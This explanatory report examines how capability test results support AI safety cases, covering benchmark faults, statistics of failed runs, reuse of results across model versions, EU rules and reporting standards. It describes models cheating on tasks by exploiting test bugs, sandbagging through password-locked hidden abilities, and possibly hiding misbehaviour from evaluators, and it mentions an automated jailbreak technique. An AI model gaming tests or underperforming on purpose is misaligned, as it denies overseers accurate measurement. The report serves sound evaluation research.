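A model can also fail because the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI companies widely used to measure programming ability. Each problem comes from a real project, and a model solves it if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

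The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected other correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. But it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty problems may therefore account for most of the apparent room for improvement.

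The benchmark also inflated scores because models had seen some of its problems in training. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original solutions or specific details of the descriptions for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A score on this benchmark is therefore not a safe lower or upper bound on programming ability.

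OpenAI had tried to prevent such faults by having three experts check each problem before it entered the benchmark in 2024. Every problem also already had a human solution that passed its tests, but that shows only that the task is possible, not that the tests accept other correct answers. Evaluators need to look at the answers that tests reject, especially on tasks that every model fails.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well. This makes the flat curve that McFadyen and colleagues found on SWE-Bench Pro harder to interpret. Even with ten runs per task, their models solved about 70% of the tasks, roughly what one would expect if the other 30% were impossible. That may be a coincidence, since some faults could make tasks easier, but a developer could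 not assume the curve had levelled off at the limit of the models' ability.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make it impossible to settle on a score at all. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. Its estimate of the model's time horizon changes greatly with the way it scores these runs:

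| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats skill at exploiting a test as equal to skill at the task. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so it provides no useful upper bound.

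METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A safety case that uses this work should cite METR's conclusion with those reasons, not just the 11.3-hour figure. The case would then depend partly on OpenAI's own scores and on the assumption that the model had not departed sharply from the trend.

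Testers can reduce the problem by repairing the tasks and running them again. METR thinks the prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. In the meantime, a report should give the number of cheating runs and the score under each way of counting those runs. METR's report gives these scores.

In 2026, UK AISI could no longer set an upper bound on the newest models' capabilities because they solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its capture-the-flag set, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Finding an upper bound requires tasks that the model fails. The longest task in the set takes a person about 12 hours, so the institute could not determine how quickly the models would start to fail on longer ones.

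### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

If a model underperforms on purpose, better tools and larger budgets may not reveal what it can do. Researchers study this behavior, called sandbagging, by training models to hide an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses experiments in which models imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. In other experiments, prompting alone was enough to recover it for multiple-choice questions, but one type of model showed its coding ability only after fine-tuning.

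The same work argues that some hidden abilities can't be found by observing an unchanged model's behaviour, however many tests are run. Fine-tuning, or adding random noise to the model's internal values, can reveal such an ability because it changes the model. Whether testers had access to the weights, or could at least fine-tune the model, is therefore important evidence in a safety case about how thorough the testing was.

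Fine-tuning can also fail by chance. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that fine-tuning results varied widely from run to run with few demonstrations. A method that intervenes in selected parts of the model was more consistent. On one model, it recovered more ability with four demonstrations than full fine-tuning did with sixteen. One failed fine-tuning attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden capability.

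Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends checking a testing procedure on a model known to have the ability, which she calls a positive control. This provides a number that the reviewer would otherwise have to guess. In the earlier example, a failed test raised a reviewer's confidence that a model lacked a skill from 80% to 91%, on the assumption that the test misses 40% of the models that have the skill. If a positive control showed that it misses only 5% of them, the same failure would raise the reviewer's confidence to

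0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.99.

According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build password-locked models, which hide an ability, but almost never report how often their procedures uncover it. That success rate would also be too optimistic if the model under test hid its ability better than the password-locked model did. Researchers know that a password-locked model is hiding something, and they chose how it does so.

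Evaluation awareness makes sandbagging possible, but a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily perform worse on it. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could read the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI told it about incidents from internal use. METR was reassured that the model's bad behaviour, such as cheating, was fairly obvious, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse.

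If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become *more* worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think a conventional pre-release test could settle whether it had, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise objects that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

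Claims that a model is sandbagging need good evidence too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which UK AISI criticised many tests for deceptive behaviour because they relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Some researchers replied that the criticism did not apply to all such tests, as the institute had acknowledged. To show that awareness of being tested lowered a model's score, testers would have to compare its performance on equally difficult tasks that look more and less like tests. A mention of testing in the model's reasoning is a reason to run that comparison, but does not by itself show that awareness lowered the score.

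### No successes in ten runs

A capable model can also fail every run by chance. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For ten attempts, the bound is 26%, so a model that failed all ten of UK AISI's usual runs of a task might still succeed about one time in four. Testers need 299 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 1%. When the number of attempts, *n*, is large, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

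An attacker may be able to make more attempts than the testers did. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of success per attempt. It has a 74% chance of failing all of ten test runs (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). But an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78).

A developer can calculate how many test runs it needs from the number of attempts an attacker might make. To keep the chance of any success in 50 attempts below 10%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.2%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,400 runs without a success. At 100 million tokens per run, the limit in UK AISI's simulated networks, those runs would use roughly 140 billion tokens. A precursor task would be more practical, since a model anywhere near the dangerous level would often succeed at it.

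Results with some successes are also uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for its success rate. The newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%. If both versions had the same success rate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 37% of the time. These runs alone therefore don't show that the newer version is better at the attack.

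These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Kaur warns that groups of similar prompts contain less information than their number suggests, and gives an approximate correction that divides the number of runs by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With 300 runs in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 158, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.9%. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each in response to the last answer, has carried out one trial and not a hundred.

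Readers often can't do these calculations because the basic numbers are missing. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

Even a very low bound on the success rate applies only to repeats of the same task under the same conditions. Three hundred failures with poor tools show only that the model rarely succeeds with those tools. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts doesn't limit the rate for another set unless someone can justify a link between them.

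Spreading the same number of runs over more tasks tests a wider range but leaves more doubt about each task. Suppose a model fails 300 runs, ten on each of 30 tasks. Its average success rate on those tasks is probably below 1%, but it could still have a 20% success rate on one of them, because it would fail all ten runs of that task 11% of the time. An attacker who discovered that task could attempt it and ignore the other 29.

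## For which system, and for how long, does a result hold?

A safety case concerns a particular system and setting, but testers measure one version of a model, under test conditions, on a certain date. Anyone who later cites the result in a safety case is also claiming that these differences don't matter. After UK AISI's incident in July 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the versions the institute had tested "aren't available to the general public". That is reassuring about the incident, but anyone citing the institute's results in a safety case for the public versions would have to explain why the results apply to those versions too.

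### Differences between the tested and released systems

A single model name can cover many versions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can sign as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, mentions versions with different fine-tuning, tools and protections. The tested and released systems can differ in at least seven ways:

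- The checkpoint. Training that continues after the tested version can add skills.
- The tools and surrounding software. A model that can run code may manage tasks that it can't do with text alone.
- Memory. A model that keeps notes between sessions could continue an attack over several days, which a test that starts each run afresh would not reveal.
- Safeguards, which developers often remove for capability tests.
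- Fine-tuning by customers after release.
- The users. A company's own engineers have more access to a model than the public does.
- The form of release. If people reach the model only through the developer's servers (an API), the developer can monitor use and withdraw the model. Nobody can recall open weights, which anyone can download.

Some of these differences make a result more convincing. An inability argument needs the tested system to be at least as capable as the released one. If a model fails a task despite having good tools, a large computing budget and no safeguards, and the developer releases a more restricted version, the failure is also evidence that the released version can't do the task. For a safeguard argument, the released filters must be at least as strong as the ones the testers failed to get past.

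Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer no longer controls which version people use. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning. Tests of the released version could miss what the model can do after someone trains it on the data that was filtered out.

These comparisons are possible only if the safety case describes the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails.

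### Carrying a result over

Repeating every test on every version would be slow and expensive, so developers look for ways to reuse results. One way is to test a checkpoint during training and apply the result to the finished model, assuming that the remaining training won't add the ability being tested. That assumption is plausible if the remaining training only adjusts the model's tone, but much less plausible if the ability is hacking and the remaining training is reinforcement learning on programming tasks. For example, when UK AISI tested Mythos Preview a second time, a newer checkpoint completed a simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete.

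A developer can also infer that a weaker model lacks a dangerous capability because a stronger model failed the evaluation for it. This assumes that the stronger model is better at the relevant skill, which an overall ranking doesn't establish. A small model trained heavily on biology might be worse than a large general model at almost everything but better at designing a protein. The assumption is safer when the weaker model is a smaller member of the same family, trained on the same data and tested with the same tools.

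Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which it sets below the level it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before its next regular tests won't reach the dangerous level either. This works only if capabilities grow no faster than expected. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert *C* hours, that the length of task models can complete doubles every *d* months, and that the developer tests every *T* months. The alert threshold *A* then has to be no higher than

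*A* = *C* × 2^(−*T*/*d*).

If the dangerous level is 40 hours, the doubling time is four months and the developer tests every six months, the alert threshold should be about 14 hours. But if the doubling time is actually three months, a model just under 14 hours could have a successor that reaches 40 hours after four and a half months, six weeks before the next test. The threshold should have been 10 hours. UK AISI found that the doubling time on its narrow cyber tasks has shortened, so a developer who extrapolates from past growth may set the threshold too high.

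The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level also has to allow for measurement error. METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon had an interval from 5 to 40 hours, which would cover both levels in this example.

The remaining option is partial retesting. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses using cheaper automated tests to flag worrying models before carrying out costly assessments. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that could reduce the cost further by continuing an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stopping where they are precise or stable enough.

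Partial retesting assumes that the cheap test will detect a dangerous change. Suppose a developer releases ten updates, each with a 5% chance of adding a dangerous skill, and the cheap test catches 90% of such changes. The chance of missing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

If the test catches only half of them, the chance is about 22%. Few developers could say which number is closer to the truth, because finding out would require running both the cheap and expensive tests on many versions.

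### The EU's rule for similar models

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has a rule for reusing results. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Under the rule, a company that has signed the Code may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must make the comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons but not on cyber attacks.

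The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. In the second case, the EU's AI Office must also have received the report on the model. The company has to know the reference model well, which the Code presumes for its own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

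1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
2. On every relevant light-weight benchmark, the model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

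The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. In return, it can skip some duties for the new model, including the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company doesn't have to update its report every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies also don't have to publish summaries for such models, so the public may see little of the reasoning behind a comparison.

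The second condition is strict because one higher score can disqualify a model. It is less useful when a benchmark has become too easy. If the old and new models both score 98%, the condition is met even if the new model is far better at harder tasks. The Code requires the benchmarks to be at least state of the art, which should exclude such tests, provided someone notices they are out of date.

The third condition covers only *known* differences, so a company that investigates less will find fewer reasons to retest. Its benchmark scores and its duty to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office provide some protection against this.

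Requiring a full assessment of newer reference models also seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. Without that requirement, a company could compare each new model with the previous one. If five models in a row each scored two points higher than their predecessor, the fifth would score ten points higher than the only model that anybody had fully assessed.

Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment. This exemption matters less as they age, since a new frontier model is unlikely to score as low as they did. Another weakness is that when a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped. The company's model could therefore remain in use for half a year after the main reason for trusting it had disappeared.

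In a safety case, the rule would support the claim that the new model is no riskier than the reference model. The developer would still need to argue that the reference model is safe.

### Why results expire

Even if a developer never changes a model, other people can find ways to improve its performance. Better software alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%.

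Cheaper computing has a similar effect. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, an attacker has up to $1,000 to spend. If the price of running a model halves every six months, the same $1,000 buys four times as many tokens after a year. If the model's score keeps growing by *g* points for each tenfold increase in tokens, the attacker's expected gain over the year is

*g* × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6*g*.

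If *g* were 10, an unchanged model's score would rise by about six points. A developer that matched its testing budget to what an attacker could afford would therefore have to retest when prices fell.

Results about safeguards can become outdated even faster, since a single new attack may invalidate them. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If testers had tried and failed to break a model's filters in January, their result would not have covered that technique.

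A successful attack can also become less worrying when the companies that might be targeted repair the flaws the model exploited or improve their monitoring. A developer could argue that the ability is now less dangerous, but it would have to show that the likely victims had made these improvements.

A safety case can state in advance how much change it allows for. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer includes two buffers. The first, whose size depends on a forecast, covers one year of expected improvements in prompts and surrounding software. The second covers further training with about a tenth of the computing power used in pre-training. Once the model exceeds these buffers, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

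The EU's Code similarly requires developers to include a safety margin that takes account of later capability improvements and possible shortcomings in the tests. They must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. New tools, more computing power during use, serious incidents, near misses and better evaluation methods can require an updated report. For its most capable models, a company must normally provide an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

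*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives a reason to specify an end date or end condition. Google DeepMind's argument depended on its model lacking skills such as awareness of its own situation. But some of these skills make a model more useful, so the company would be working to add them. The reviewers recommended that the case include an argument about which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

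### Safety cases that use monitored indicators

In some industries, engineers update a safety case with measurements from the system in use. Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety cases" for this approach, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators, measurements chosen to reveal possible violations of the safety claims. Cârlan and colleagues applied dynamic safety cases to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

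For an inability claim, an indicator could be the model's monthly score on a fixed set of hacking tasks when it runs with the best agent software the public can download. The developer would choose a limit well below the dangerous level. If the score rose above the limit, the developer would mark the inability claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. It would then have to gather new evidence, restrict access or switch to another argument.

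Some methods also recalculate the risk as measurements come in. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) do this by connecting safety indicators to the risk model behind the safety case, using the example of an aircraft that taxis autonomously. A related method, described in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), uses monitoring to raise or lower confidence in a claim.

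A simple update of this kind could mislead an AI developer. Suppose that a model failed all of 100 test runs before release. If the developer began by treating every success rate as equally likely, its estimate after *s* successes in *n* runs would be

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

or about 1%. Six months later, testers with better tools record 3 successes in 50 runs. Combining all 150 runs gives an estimate of 2.6%, but the new runs alone give 7.7%. The old failures no longer describe what an attacker can do, and including them makes the model look safer than it is. An aircraft's past performance is a better guide to its future because nobody is constantly discovering ways to make the same aircraft more powerful.

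*CUBICS* (2026) also points out that monitors typically show only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how likely it is to fail. The conditions the system was operating in may also be uncertain. An AI developer has the same difficulty when it can't tell whether a user asking about a software flaw is a defender or a criminal.

The developer also has to decide which parts of the case to monitor. In *ACCESS* (2024), a method for building assurance cases, practitioners choose which parts to connect to live data. The automatic checks show whether the case is still valid but don't control the system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes other research in which software changes the argument itself when it detects a hazard. Letting software rewrite a frontier AI safety case seems unwise for now, because a new hazard may require a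 new line of argument and not just an updated number.

Regular retests are probably better indicators for inability claims than incident counts, because serious misuse is rare, attackers hide it, and a developer can't see what people do with open weights on their own computers. The developer also needs to decide in advance who can restrict the model when any indicator passes its limit.

### Tests before training, internal use and release

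Many tests take place shortly before public release, when the developer may already have been using the model internally for weeks or months. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), during this period an employee could misuse the model, an outsider could steal it, or the model could take harmful actions on its own. A safety case that the developer completes just before release comes too late to prevent any of these harms.

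Some safety policies and laws do address earlier stages. METR found that company policies include testing during training as well as before and after deployment. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, both the EU's Code and laws in California and New York require plans for managing risks from internal use. But the Code requires a full risk assessment only before the model goes on the market or when conditions change. At earlier points, which the developer can define by training progress or user access, the Code accepts lighter tests unless those tests or other information suggest more are needed.

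Later in 2026, governments paid more attention to development itself. On 12 October, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which describes what the institute sees as the emerging challenges for frontier AI organisations and the technical practices they most urgently need, and how it will help develop those practices. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as guidance on gaps that appear during training and evaluation. The institute still plans to develop the practices with industry and others, so developers can't yet cite them as an agreed standard.

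Four days later, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask organisations to assess risks before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment, and to begin only when their leaders are satisfied.

Earlier testing has its own problem, because training may continue while the testers work. The EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If training doesn't pause, the result is about four weeks out of date when it arrives. A developer could use each result only for the next step, such as giving 50 more employees access, and retest before the step after that.

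### Choosing what to rerun

A developer's only government result may be for an earlier version of its model. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it focused on systems likely to match or beat the best available, so it may not test every update. Access can also depend on politics. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reported that UK AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. It also reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold other new models until US authorities had tested them. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

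A hypothetical developer wants to claim that its new model has less than a 10% chance per attempt of taking over a small company network. Three months ago, a government institute tested an earlier checkpoint with its safeguards off. The checkpoint failed all 30 attempts at a simulated attack, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 9.5%. The institute also tested the model's biology skills and tried to break its filters. Since then, the developer has trained the model further on programming, given it memory and a tool for running code, and replaced one of the filters.

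| Part of the earlier work | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model, simulated network and human scores | Reuse after a check | The new training doesn't affect them, but attackers may have better tools or larger budgets |
| Cyber result | Rerun | Programming practice could improve hacking |
| Elicitation | Redo with the new tools | The earlier test did not include memory or the tool for running code |
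| Check for sandbagging | Rerun | The training has changed the model |
| Biology result | Run a cheap test first | The new training wasn't about biology, though it may have had side effects |
| Safeguard result | Rerun | The developer has replaced a filter |

The developer might try to avoid rerunning the cyber evaluation by making a quick comparison. Suppose it gives both versions the same 200 short hacking tasks, and the old version solves 52% and the new one 61%. The 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 19 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The difference is not statistically significant, but a gain of 19 points is still possible, so the comparison can't justify reusing the old result.

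The developer also can't add the old failures to a few new ones. If the new version failed ten attempts, combining them with the earlier 30 would give an upper bound of 7%, but that calculation assumes the two versions are equally capable. The ten new attempts alone give a bound of 26%. To support its claim, the developer needs 29 failures in a row from the new version with the new tools.

For biology, the cheap test has to be hard enough to detect an improvement. If the old and new versions both score 97%, the developer should choose a harder test. If the new version does no better on that test, the developer can reasonably reuse the old biology result, provided that the new tools don't help with the tasks in the risk model.

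If there isn't enough time for the reruns, the developer could postpone the release, or release the earlier checkpoint with the tools and filters that the institute tested. Removing only the new tools would not be enough, because the model would still have the extra programming training. If the institute can't get access to the new version, the developer will have to run the simulation itself. The developer will then have an independent result for the old checkpoint, but only its own result for the model it wants to release.

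## Can others rely on a result they did not produce?

Reviewers of a safety case usually have to judge its test results from a written account, and a missing detail can change what a result means. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as the earlier o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

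OpenAI named the format in its report, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so OpenAI hadn't hidden anything. But anyone who cited the two equal scores as evidence that o3 was no more capable than o1 would probably have been wrong.

### What a reader needs to know

A reader can't judge whether an evaluation's tasks reflect the danger it is meant to measure without seeing any of them. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the description whether the questions require facts or planning, or how detailed a good answer has to be. A set of 33 questions also gives an imprecise score. If a model answered 20 correctly, the 95% interval for its score on similar questions would run from about 44% to 75%.

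Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They acknowledge that the comparison is flawed on the virology test, where the experts answered a harder format than the model did.

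To identify what the testers ran, a reader needs to know the model's checkpoint, its safeguards and whose servers it ran on, not just its name. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice document from the international network of government institutes, explains that different providers may serve the same model with different input limits or with its weights stored less precisely. Either difference can change what the model can do.

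Prompts, tools and computing budgets show how hard the testers tried. The number of runs shows how much chance could have affected the score, but only if the report includes every run. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a certain kind of task, and a developer tests it five times, each time on 20 new tasks. In any one test, the model has about an 11% chance of solving three or fewer tasks, which is a score of 15% or less. If the developer publishes only the lowest of the five scores, the chance that the published score is 15% or less rises to about 43%.

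*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for evaluation reports, therefore includes questions about unreported runs of the evaluation on earlier versions of the model and about when each audience received the results. If a company saw a draft weeks before publication, a reader may want to know what changed in between.

### Reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned these needs into a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. After consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, they chose 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, performance, baselines, and interpretation. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point for each it meets only minimally, and no points for the rest.

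The criterion on thresholds is probably the most useful for a safety case. For full credit, a report has to state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the testers chose those scores before the test. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot at an expert level. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that it can, and would lead to further testing.

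Other criteria concern grading. If a language model marks the answers, the report should name the model and say whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that automated graders can recognise answers from models in their own family and give them higher scores.

STREAM rates how well a test is reported, not how well it is designed, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a badly designed experiment. McCaslin and colleagues say nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. It is useful for a safety case because a reviewer could find the design flaw from the report and record it as a defeater. The first version doesn't cover uplift studies or red-teaming. Its designers think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cyber security.

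The network's document, completed in July 2026, also advises testers to split the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. They explore the model's behaviour on two to five tasks, improve the prompts and settings on 70–80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20–30% for the score they report. Without this separation, testers may tune their prompts to the tasks they report on, and the score will be too high. An inflated score is the safer mistake in an inability argument, but it would mislead anyone comparing two versions of a model.

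The split makes the final score less precise. With 200 tasks, the score would come from 40 to 60 of them. For a model that solves half, the 95% margin of error would be 13 to 15 points either way, compared with 7 points for the full set. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says testers with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning.

NAAIMES also asks testers to keep complete logs and to record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the evaluation code. It asks them to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. A reviewer could use those labels to check whether a published score came from a run the testers had planned as final.

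The document doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out uplift studies and tests of agents, safeguards and propensity, so it only partly helps with a result like the one from "The Last Ones". The network plans to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

American guidance is similarly unfinished. In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, which the network then built on. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results. A companion publication, announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, covers the statistical validity of benchmark results.

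### How three system cards scored

Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. The reports were from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors discussed the disagreements, and each company had a chance to object.

For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. For eight of them, at least one report met it fully. No report met the remaining seven. Results for individual tests were lower:

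- The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk.
- The Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

None of the reports included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last two omissions are serious for an inability argument. Without the elicitation details, a reader can't tell how strongly a failure indicates inability. And if the company doesn't say which results would have changed its conclusion, a reader can't rule out that it would have called the model safe whatever the score.

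These numbers are for 2025. The reports came out before STREAM, so the companies couldn't have followed it. The three people who made the comparison had all helped write the standard. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR in September 2026 that transparency was "quite poor overall".

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), a broader survey, rated the documentation of 50 models with an automated system and produced higher scores. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. But safety evaluations and critical risks made up only 45% of the score, so a company could do well and still leave out most of what a reviewer needs to know about a particular test.

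### Results from companies and from governments

Companies know their own models best because their testers can examine every checkpoint, train the model further and ask the people who built it why it behaves as it does. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes risk assessment as the work of internal teams, whom outsiders can support by confirming claims, adding independence and supplying expertise.

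The obvious objection to relying on company evaluations is that companies profit from releasing their models. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised a practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". McCaslin and colleagues cite examples from other industries, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests.

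How much this objection matters depends on the result. A company that reports a dangerous capability usually has to add safeguards or delay the release, while one that reports no such capability can release the model sooner. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore needs outside confirmation more than a claim that it has one, although a company can also use an impressive hacking score as advertising.

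Government institutes have no product to sell and can decide for themselves which risks to test. They can also use secret knowledge about attackers. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it designs its experiments and drafts its reports before it starts work on a new model. This leaves less room to adjust the method after seeing the results.

But an institute can't test well without the company's help. UK AISI said it needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model. It also wants regular discussions with the company's testers and their internal results for comparison. That help probably improves the test, but it also makes the institute's result less independent of the company's. If the company has overlooked a better way to prompt the model, the institute may overlook it too.

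The loss can be large. In the earlier example, failure on a test that misses 40% of capable models raised a reviewer's confidence that a model lacks a skill from 80% to 91%. If a company and an institute run two such tests with unrelated weaknesses and the model fails both, confidence rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 96%.

If both tests have exactly the same blind spot, the second failure adds nothing and the figure stays at 91%.

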